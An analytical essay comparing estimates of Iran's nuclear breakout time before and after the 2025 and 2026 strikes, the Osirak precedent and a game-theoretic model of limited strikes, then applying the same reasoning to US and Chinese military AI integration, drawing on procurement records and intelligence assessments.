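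Once uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, engineers still have to turn it into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly at the right instant. American agencies thought Iran could enrich its uranium and build a bomb in three to six months, according to a Reuters report carried in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Enrichment would take only about a week of that time.

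Iran's first bomb might be too large or fragile for a missile, so Iran would still have to make one small enough to fit and tough enough to survive the launch and the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. Ynet reported on 17 June that CNN's sources estimated Iran would need up to three years to build a bomb and be able to deliver it.

| Stage of work | Estimate before the June 2025 attacks |
|---|---|
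| From 60 per cent uranium to enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About one week |
| From weapons-grade uranium to a crude device | Most of three to six months |
| From a crude device to a warhead on a missile | Up to about two and a half years more |

The last figure is approximate because it comes from subtracting one estimate from another. Outside experts were less certain about the total. Sherman (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that their estimates for a bomb ready to launch ranged from months to two years.

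Only the last row of the table shows an integration lag, because it starts from a working device, and it covers only the time needed to produce one warhead. The estimate of "weeks" referred to a step before acquisition.

### What each side said before the attack

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not authorised one, though its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented. American intelligence officials had long said that Iran stopped its weapons programme in 2003. In June President Trump publicly contradicted Gabbard, saying that Iran was very close to having a weapon. She then said Iran could produce one "within weeks to months, if they decide to finalize the assembly".

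The IAEA did not report that Iran was building a bomb either. On 12 June its governing board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The Iranian news site Tabnak gives the details in its Persian text of a later IAEA report. Also on 12 June, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* that inspectors were due there on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they never went.

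Israel said Iran was approaching a "point of no return". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accused Iran of racing to build a weapon, according to TRT World's *US, Israel differ over timeline for Iran's nuclear capability* (2025). INSS, an Israeli research institute, made the argument more fully in *What Can We Learn from Israel’s Attack on Iran*, which describes Iran as speeding up enrichment, advancing its research on weapon design and becoming harder to deter.

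### How the same facts supported "weeks" and "years"

The estimates differ mostly because Kurilla counted only the time Iran needed to produce the uranium for a weapon, while CNN's sources counted the time it needed to build a weapon it could deliver. One senior American official held both views, telling CNN that Iran was "as close as you can get before building", according to Nukta's *Israel claims Iran was close to nuclear weapons* (2025).

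The short estimates also assumed that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb. Suppose Iran needs six months to build a crude device, and there is a 2 per cent chance each month (an invented figure) that its leaders decide to start. Iran *could have* the device in six months. But the chance that its leaders have decided does not reach one half for about 34 months, so the date by which Iran *will probably have* the device is about 40 months away. An analyst who leaves out the words "if they decide" can therefore report six months instead of more than three years, even though the technical facts are the same.

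Israel and the United States also disagreed about whether Iranian scientists were already working secretly on a weapon's design. If they were, they could finish much of that work before the uranium was ready, which would shorten the second stage. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had resumed such work. Israel has not published enough of its evidence for outsiders to judge who was right.

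There is a reasonable case for worrying more about the first week than the following three years, because inspectors can watch an enrichment plant, but once Iran has moved weapons-grade uranium out of it, small teams could finish the bomb in secret workshops. A "point of no return" may then mean the last day an attack could reliably stop the bomb, which comes long before the bomb exists. This argument justifies an attack only if the attack can destroy or capture the uranium.

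### The strikes of June 2025 and the time they gained

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed leading nuclear scientists between 13 and 24 June 2025. American aircraft struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, where they dropped their heaviest conventional bombs on the enrichment plant under the mountain. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. But Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reported that, according to early intelligence assessments and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, the strikes might have set the programme back by only months.

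| Who made the assessment | Time gained |
|---|---|
| CNN's sources, on the Israeli strikes alone | Several months |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, late June 2025 | A few months |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, late June 2025 | "Many years" |
| The Pentagon's spokesman, July 2025 | One to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, as reported in May 2026 | About six months |

The assessments differed partly because some officials were describing the damage to buildings and others how long Iran would need to build a bomb. A plant can be beyond repair while the uranium it produced survives elsewhere. Satellites had photographed trucks at Fordow on 19 June. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst, told Fortune (2025) that Iran could plausibly have driven away its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, since the canisters are fairly easy to move. Centrifuges are more delicate, but Iran had been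 making them for four years without IAEA oversight and may have had spares.

The six-month figure comes from the later Reuters report. Bulin, who summarised it for the Ukrainian news site Babel, writes that before the June war the agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb, and that after the war they raised this to nine months to a year. By the later estimate, Iran would have had a bomb between April and July 2026 if it had begun building one in July 2025. But in May 2026 the agencies still estimated that Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb, so they evidently thought it hadn't started.

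The attack left the United States and Israel with less information about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA had inspected Iranian sites almost daily before the attack. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA and Iran agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's programme.

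Losing inspectors can cancel the benefit of lengthening the time Iran needs to build a bomb. Before the attack, Iran would have needed three to six months, and inspectors might have noticed the rush within days, leaving other governments most of that time to react. If Iran needed nine months to a year after the attack, but foreign spies took seven months to discover a secret effort, governments would have two to five months to react, slightly less than before.

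### The war of 2026

The American and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 other senior officials. Trump has long insisted the war's purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Judged by that purpose, it was a preventive war. American agencies thought Iran could build a crude device in nine months to a year, but only if it chose to.

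Little in that estimate seems to explain why war was more urgent in February 2026 than six months earlier. Trump's claim to have obliterated the programme, which the White House was still defending in May 2026 (JNS, 2026), makes the urgency harder to explain. The claim is compatible with an urgent need for war if the administration feared that Iran would rebuild the programme or use the surviving uranium. The June campaign had also badly weakened Iran's air defences, which Iran could be expected to repair. That opportunity may also have influenced the decision, as opportunity did when Israel attacked Egypt in 1956.

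The war did little to lengthen the agencies' estimate, which was unchanged in May. Israel hit several important nuclear sites, but the attackers concentrated on conventional military targets. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and others argued that the estimate left out part of the war's benefit, because without air defences Iran could not protect its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a bomb. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on somebody detecting the rush and knowing where to strike.

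By August the main nuclear sites were badly damaged, but the uranium had apparently survived. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) cites an IAEA estimate that the stock could make nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. The processing would require working centrifuges, and nobody outside Iran knows how many it still has. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported new alarm in September about a site called Pickaxe Mountain and noted that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike it.

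In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it had not been able to verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it to a weapon, but it has not found that Iran has done so. Grossi said in June that most people believed the highly enriched uranium was still near Isfahan. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is also "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it never visited. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in tunnels there, but they have not confirmed this.

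Iran's intentions are as uncertain as the status of its uranium. The American judgment of March 2025 rested partly on Khamenei's refusal to authorise a nuclear weapon. That decision now belongs to his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, who has seen Iran attacked twice when it had no such weapon.

Qatar and Pakistan brokered a deal in June 2026 that collapsed within weeks, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026). Iran has kept the Strait of Hormuz closed, and the United States is blockading Iranian ports. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that in early December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

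A settlement faces a commitment problem because neither side can easily prove its future intentions: Iran that it will never build a bomb, and the United States and Israel that they would not attack Iran once it had no enriched uranium. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December that Iran had been attacked three times during negotiations, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, and Iran wants a guarantee against further attacks before it resumes talks.

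### Iraq after the 1981 attack

People who favour striking nuclear sites often cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. The reactor had not started operating, and governments disagreed widely about how much plutonium it could make. Reiter collected their estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. The Israelis expected about 8 kilograms a year, the French 4, the Iraqis 2, and the CIA 1. If a sophisticated bomb needs 5 kilograms, the reactor would have made enough for one in under eight months by the Israeli estimate, and in five years by the CIA's.

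All these figures depend on nobody noticing. Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed, because making one bomb's worth would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site every day. France could then have cut off the fuel.

After the attack, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It switched from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it hid from inspectors. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years after the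 attack, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

Defenders of the attack reply, correctly, that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. But Iraq's scientists also had not fully worked out how to compress the core, start the chain reaction or make a bomb small enough to deliver, and the loss of a reactor doesn't explain those problems. Reiter concludes that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even if Israel had left the reactor standing.

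The dispute is over what Saddam would have done if Israel had not attacked. Reiter cites a former Iraqi scientist's claim that Saddam ordered a bomb as early as 1979, though other Iraqis and a former weapons inspector have questioned that scientist's reliability. The Arms Control Association describes a programme that lacked direction on the eve of the attack, with two senior scientists under arrest and a war with Iran draining the budget. If that is right, the attack gave Saddam a reason to organise a programme that had been making no progress.

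By contrast, Iran in 2025 already had the uranium and much of the knowledge, so an attack could not set it back to an early stage as easily, though it could still lead Iran to continue the work in secret.

### How the option of limited strikes can lead to war

Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, shows how being good at limited attacks, which he calls "hassling", can backfire. Such attacks look like a way to avoid war because a few bombs or a computer virus can slow a rival's programme with far smaller losses than an invasion. His examples include Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007.

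In his model, a rising state chooses how large a programme to build. Its rival sees the programme and then accepts it, hassles it or goes to war. If there is no war yet, the two states bargain over a stake worth 1. The rising state doesn't know exactly how easily its rival can hassle. The rival is "reluctant" if hassling is hard for it and "willing" if it is easy.

Let F measure how cheaply the rival can hassle. Removing an amount h from the programme costs it h²/F. The best amount to remove is F/2, which costs F/4 and leaves a net gain of F/4. The rival therefore goes to war only if the programme is larger than

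**both sides' costs of war + F/4.**

A rival that is better at limited strikes will tolerate a larger programme before it resorts to war. The rising state knows this. It can stay safe by building only up to the limit of a rival that is reluctant to use limited strikes, or it can build up to the higher limit of a rival that is willing to use them and risk war if its rival turns out to be reluctant.

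Schram gives a numerical example in which the two sides' costs of war add up to 0.5 and the rival has a 20 per cent chance of being reluctant. The table shows what happens when the rival gets better at hassling. F rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for a reluctant rival and from 0.7 to 1.3 for a willing one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest programme a reluctant rival tolerates | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Largest programme a willing rival tolerates | 0.675 | 0.825 |
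| Rising state's expected payoff if it plays safe | 0.395 | 0.17 |
| Rising state's expected payoff if it gambles | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20 per cent |

Before the improvement, the rising state gains little by risking a large programme, so it builds a small one. Afterwards, a willing rival would destroy so much of a small programme that the rising state does better to build a large one and accept the risk. The improvement leaves the rival no better off, and a willing rival's payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

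More effective strikes can also do harm without causing a war. If they make it easier for the rising state to predict that its rival will respond with limited attacks instead of an invasion, the rising state can safely build more, and the rival has to bomb more. But a state that could destroy any programme with almost no effort or losses might persuade its rivals not to start one.

Schram applies the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In December 1998 the United States had bombed Iraq for four days over its obstruction of weapons inspectors. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had kept inspectors out mainly to hide Iraq's weaknesses from Iran, and that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike. He seems to have expected more bombing rather than an invasion. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

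The American estimate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the same structure as the later ones about Iran. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could make a bomb within several months to a year if it obtained weapons-grade material abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to produce the material itself.

Schram's account of 2003 is plausible but incomplete. The United States had become much more willing to invade after the attacks of September 2001, and Saddam may have been slow to see it. He let inspectors back in November 2002, when American troops were gathering. This supports Schram's claim that a threat of war deters better than a threat of air strikes, though by then it was too late to save the regime.

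Iran's behaviour between the two wars broadly fits the model. Its leaders had survived a twelve-day campaign when they refused to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and they may have expected another short campaign at worst. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), a study of the Israeli air campaign, was less optimistic and said the pause could lead to a wider and longer war. But Iran had another reason to keep inspectors out, much like Saddam's. It has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and a government that believes this will hide its uranium whether it expects a limited attack or a full-scale war.

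## American and Chinese estimates of each other's military AI

Estimates of Iran's nuclear programme started from an amount of uranium that inspectors had measured. The United States and China have no comparable measurement of each other's military AI. Each knows fairly well which models the other has, because companies announce them and outsiders test them, but can see much less of how the other's armed forces use them. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about integration.

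### What American officials have published

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, released its annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States. The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, reports that they also said China aimed to become the world leader in AI by 2030. The previous year's assessment gave the same date, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. Readers could mistake this national goal for an estimate of when AI will make the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, fight better.

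The Pentagon's yearly report on China's military deals more with how the PLA hopes to fight. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws two concepts from it. In "system destruction warfare", which the Pentagon thinks is probably the main theory behind Chinese planning, the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. In "multi-domain precision warfare", it would use AI to help find the weak points to strike. An army can have a good concept long before it can carry it out, as the Soviet army did with the reconnaissance-strike complex.

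According to SANA, the Syrian state news agency, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Chinese exercises in 2026 had included AI that recognises targets and assigns them to weapons, as well as decision aids for commanders. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports the commission's finding that Chinese-made processors still lag behind American ones, so the PLA is trying to get Nvidia's. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, adds that the commission saw steady progress towards a 2027 milestone for being ready to invade Taiwan. That milestone is a planned date, as were the completion dates of Russia's rearmament before 1914.

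Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The committees mainly investigated how American businesses use these models. They obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding firm Anysphere, and received classified briefings. They also examined Chinese military purchasing notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes.

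| Date of notice | Models named | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
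| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A range where personnel practise cyber operations |

The notices show that little separates a Chinese company's release of a model from the military's acquisition of it, but they are much weaker evidence of its use in combat. Any large organisation might try two of the five uses, office work and medicine, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The cyber range is the most interesting use because it suggests that somebody planned to train people with the model. The committees also had "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a military cyber unit pointed to a channel between the company and the unit, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

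The committees' chairmen went further in their foreword, writing that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. In September an American AI company had reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software, about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, a gap hardly different from six months. The chairmen's stronger point was that anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

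Cyber attack may also be the use of AI with the shortest integration lag. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days, according to public reports that the House committees cite. The attacker needed no new doctrine or supply line. A military that wants to shut down an enemy's radars just as its missiles arrive has a harder task, because its hackers must time their attack to match the missile strike.

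### What a procurement request can prove

The PLA's requests for bids are the fullest public evidence of what it is trying to do with AI. Probasco and her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, using keyword searches and a language model to pick them out of a larger set of purchasing documents. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese text of those on command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

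The PLA wanted AI for nearly everything in those fields. It asked for tools to detect American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite signals, make and detect fake videos, and predict unrest from news and social media. It also asked for a system that could control more than 80 airborne vehicles at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas and expected a good number to fail.

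A request for bids is good evidence that the office issuing it wanted something, had money for it and did not yet have enough of it. It is probably more reliable evidence than a parade, because an office that misdescribed its needs would get the wrong bids. But Probasco and colleagues note that the requests do not show whether any company delivered a working product or whether the PLA adopted it. They also saw no classified requests and no requests for major weapons. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check how typical the quoted examples are.

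An analyst who knows only the number of requests cannot work out how many usable systems the PLA has. As a hypothetical example, if a third of 9,000 requests led to a contract, half of the products worked and one in five of those reached a trained unit, the PLA would have 300 usable systems. If the fractions were two-thirds, three-quarters and one-half, it would have 2,250.

Contract awards are one step closer to use than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. The PLA may not publish every award, and one award need not match one request, so the lower number of awards doesn't show that two-thirds of the requests failed. The notices do show that companies and institutes were given work.

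CSET's own researchers have not always distinguished the steps between research and adoption. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* states that the PLA "is actively adopting" commercial language models, and cites requests to deploy such models as evidence. Putting a finished model on a military server is closer to adoption than commissioning research, but it doesn't show whether officers use the model for anything important or would trust it in a war.

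### Inventing AI and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, who wrote *Engines of Power* with Allan Dafoe, argued in 2023 that assessments of technological power pay too much attention to who invents things and too little to how widely a country adopts them. He thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. The Soviet Union had one too, and outsiders who judged it by its scientific achievements overrated it. The United States of the late nineteenth century, by contrast, was better at using inventions than at making them.

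If Ding is right, an American who infers the PLA's strength from DeepSeek's test scores will overestimate it. If AI resembles electricity, the PLA's strength also depends heavily on how closely it is tied to China's AI companies, so analysts can assess those ties. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to create them.

The award notices are a rough measure of how far it has succeeded. They list 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related contract, of which 1,222 (78 per cent) won only one. The PLA was evidently reaching well beyond its usual suppliers. But CSET found that eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or institutes with ties to the defence sector. Many of the requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which keeps out the newest firms, although the PLA did ask for models from DeepSeek, a company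 founded in 2023.

The old suppliers still lead, but many newcomers are getting small orders. Those orders could be the start of a broad civilian contribution or just a way of buying parts. One would need the same count for 2025 and 2026 to tell, and in particular to see whether the firms that won a single trial contract later won a larger one.

Ding's argument does not necessarily favour the United States. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford University's AI Index, which ranked the country 24th for AI adoption, at 28 per cent, against 61 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. These figures are civilian, and a military can be ahead of or behind its society, but they give little reason to assume that America will be quicker to use AI because it invented more of the technology.

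### Training, commanders and the purge

China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. RAND (2025) notes that analysts have had no first-hand evidence of the PLA's fighting ability since then, and that attempts to judge it from doctrine, training and exercises have had mixed results at best. It adds that many experts badly overestimated Russia's army in 2022, partly because its stocks of advanced weapons impressed them.

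*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from a Chinese expression for what long peace does to an army. It draws on written sources and interviews with naval, air force and army operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who have encountered the PLA. It concludes that the PLA has improved in almost every area but would face serious trouble in a war with a major power. Each PLA unit has both a commander and a political commissar, who may disagree or slow each other down. The services now have standing joint commands, but the habits they need to fight together are changing more slowly than their formal structure.

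Two of their findings bear directly on AI. The PLA could struggle with *dynamic targeting*, which means finding, hitting and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance. Many of the decision aids in the procurement requests are meant to help with this. They also describe corruption that includes falsified training certificates, maintenance books and proficiency reports. If those records are false, Chinese leaders don't know how long their integration lag is. A foreign spy who stole the records would be misled too, and an AI system trained on them would learn the same errors.

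The list compiled by Jones and colleagues is not an overall grade, because they set out to examine weaknesses as a counterweight to studies that dwell on strengths. The people they interviewed have mostly watched Chinese ships and aircraft in peacetime and have not seen how a Chinese headquarters works under pressure. Some officers also have a reason to rate themselves above their Chinese counterparts.

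Others are more impressed by the PLA. T2COM G-2 (2026), an intelligence staff of the US Army, credits a decade of training reforms with major improvements in the PLA's ability to combine different arms and services. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues that critics who point to corruption and too much political indoctrination overlook how far the force has changed under Xi Jinping. Both sides think the PLA is getting better, but they disagree about whether it is good enough yet, and only the pessimists suggest what is holding it back. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a German study from 2025, concludes that joint operations will have to wait for a new generation of commanders, which would take much longer than a six-month software contract.

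China's current generation of senior commanders is leaving faster than expected. On 24 January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Five of the six members whom Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 have now been removed or placed under investigation. The two remaining members are Xi and a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

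Jaehwan Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) compares this purge with what the PLA says about AI in its own newspaper. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles published in the *PLA Daily* between January 2018 and June 2026, and found that the number stating that a human commander has the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. He sees a contradiction in the PLA insisting on experienced commanders while running out of them. He argues that the purge and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi distrusts his officers and hopes machines will make up for them.

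The first part of this is weaker than the raw numbers make it look, because the newspaper's coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513. Statements about commanders rose from roughly 4.7 per hundred AI articles to 6.1. Articles linking AI to command about tripled, which accounts for most of the rise in the number of these statements. Lim cautions that a keyword count measures how often an official newspaper repeats a formula, not what officers believe.

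The second part has better support from other sources. Probasco and colleagues also conclude that the PLA wants decision aids partly because its leaders don't trust its officers' judgment. That distrust could lead the PLA to buy such systems sooner but take longer to use them properly. A weak staff is most likely to accept a wrong recommendation, and an officer whose superiors have just disappeared has little reason to overrule the system.

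### Does a small lead in models matter?

In testimony to the House Select Committee, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The Cipher Brief reports estimated lags of three to six months for open Chinese models, and describes such a lead as almost meaningless in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys faster, has the operational data and is willing to use AI in real work.

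The arithmetic is on Estes's side. Suppose American companies produce a model *g* months before Chinese companies match it, and the American and Chinese militaries need *A* and *C* months to integrate it. The United States will then be ahead in usable force by

**g + C − A months.**

If American models are seven months ahead and both militaries take five years to integrate new models, the United States is seven months ahead in military AI. If China takes only four years, it is five months ahead despite its worse models (7 + 48 − 60 = −5). Any honest analyst must be unsure about either lag by a year or more, and so can infer very little from the gap between models about which military is ahead.

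In cyber operations the same formula gives the opposite result. If both sides can put a new model to work in three months, a seven-month lead is more than twice as long as the lag. The lead may also regain its importance with time, because the long lag applies mostly to the first model. Once a military has connected its data, trained its staffs and settled who is responsible for what, it should be able to replace an old model with a better one fairly quickly.

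The Cipher Brief argues that China can deploy military AI faster because it can put its technology sector to work for its military immediately, while the United States has to pass a bill first. The short deadlines in the procurement requests support this, as does a January 2026 test in which a Chinese military institution showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones. Chen Yi-fan, who teaches international relations at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Military Times that the PLA had overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms.

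State television broadcast that test, but viewers could not tell whether anyone was jamming the drones or whether the soldier could repeat the result the next day. The test is still of interest because of the earlier request for a system to control more than 80 vehicles. Nobody has shown that the request led to the test, but such a link would be evidence of progress, whereas the request alone shows only what was wanted.

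There are also reasons to expect China to be slow. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the American research institute ISW, finds that the PLA has been willing to develop drones based on what it saw in Ukraine and the Middle East, but argues that its institutional inertia may give Taiwan a chance to learn more effectively. Using AI effectively in battle often requires junior officers to make decisions, which is difficult in a military whose leader is centralizing authority. My reading of this evidence is too imprecise to state in months, and nobody's numbers for *A* and *C* deserve much confidence. China probably has the shorter lag for drones and other cheap equipment that its factories already make, but there is much less reason to think it does for joint command.

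Researchers at CNAS (2026), a Washington institute, suggest asking what Chinese systems can do instead of how far behind they are. That is sensible for a defender, because a power station needs protection from a model that can break into it whether or not the Americans have a better one. But judging who would win a war requires comparing both sides' capabilities.

### How the United States looks from China

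Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Military Times that Chinese scholars openly admit in their work that their country is behind in military AI and has no way, for now, to catch up with the Americans across the board. American writers often assume instead that China expects to overtake the United States soon. Yi's reasons for caution are that the PLA lacks the operational data that American forces have built up over decades of war, and that it has not reconciled its centralised command with the delegation that AI-enabled operations require. American analysts see much the same weaknesses.

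This candour could be partly tactical, as some Soviet warnings may have been, since a Chinese researcher who wants a grant has a reason to say the Americans are far ahead. But the PLA's purchasing requests also suggest that it believes it is behind. It concentrates on American strengths at sea and in space and seeks chips that Nvidia and AMD design, and its spending would presumably be different if it believed it had caught up.

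Chinese observers have also been able to study the 2026 American war against Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System in that war, including for targeting decisions, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. Maven, which the company Palantir supplies, combines information from many sources and helps officers identify possible targets. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Military Times that AI was playing a key role in finding targets and planning strikes, and that the PLA would surely learn from it. Mahmood cites a Washington Post report from April that Chinese companies were marketing intelligence "exposing" American forces in the war.

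Outside observers could see a great many strikes in a short time, but not how much of that speed came from software and how much from experienced crews, years of planning and the damage Israel had already done to Iran's air defences. Observers had the same difficulty judging precision weapons from the 1991 Gulf War. Iran could not jam American networks or attack American satellites as China might, so success against Iran is weak evidence of how Maven would perform in the western Pacific.

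A Chinese analyst could misjudge American military AI by assuming that the military can freely use American companies' best models, because published test scores don't show limits on military use. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract, and it was the first company to put leading models on classified government networks. A dispute followed because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's models were available to the Pentagon only through the cloud, so they could not go into weapons or into equipment that soldiers carry.

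### How far American integration has gone

American military AI is furthest along in intelligence and planning. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, says AI is already in operational use in both areas and that the harder problem is at the tactical level, among units in contact with the enemy. Cloud services depend on a connection that an enemy will try to cut. In March 2026 the Army announced Project ARIA, which aims partly to make AI work where communications are poor or absent, but the work is at an early stage.

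Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an "AI Acceleration Strategy" in January 2026, arguing that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. A Cipher Brief article criticizes the budget for not reflecting the strategy, but money may not be the main obstacle. Estes says that most programmes stall between a prototype and a system people trust in operations, because they need clean data, clear authority and connections to old systems that were not designed for AI. Steckler's earlier interviews about autonomous drones pointed to similar obstacles.

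The US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, drawing on intercepted signals and public information, led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Homeland Security Newswire presents this as an example of the danger in mixing sources of different quality. It was also a case of early integration going badly. Analysts acted on the system's output before they knew how far to trust it, yet by the standard of an initial operational capability, the system might have counted as ready.

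Both countries could make the same mistake on a larger scale. The PLA has asked for systems that analyse world news and predict how events will develop. The KGB's VRYAN program had a similar aim but much less advanced technology. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a warning from the CSET researchers that militaries may flood social media with false signals or disrupt commercial satellite images to deceive such systems. A government might then misjudge its rival's readiness because the rival or a third party had deliberately fed it bad data.

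The United States appears to be ahead in military AI today. It has used AI for targeting in war, while the public evidence for China consists of exercises, displays and purchases. But Probasco and her colleagues warn that leading in AI models does not mean the American military will be better at deploying them, and the history of carriers and drones gives no reason to think that an early lead in use will last.

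### What observers could measure instead

Exercises come closest to testing whether forces can use AI in combat. The commission's finding that Chinese forces practised AI target recognition in 2026 is stronger evidence than any number of requests, but it matters how they practised. An exercise is informative if the opponent can jam the links and win, and if the same unit later repeats it with a different script. The PLA publishes outlines of what each level of its forces must be able to do, which T2COM G-2 compares with the US Army's lists of essential tasks. Analysts could watch for when those outlines require every battalion to master AI tools. Until then, the tools are probably confined to a few experimental units.

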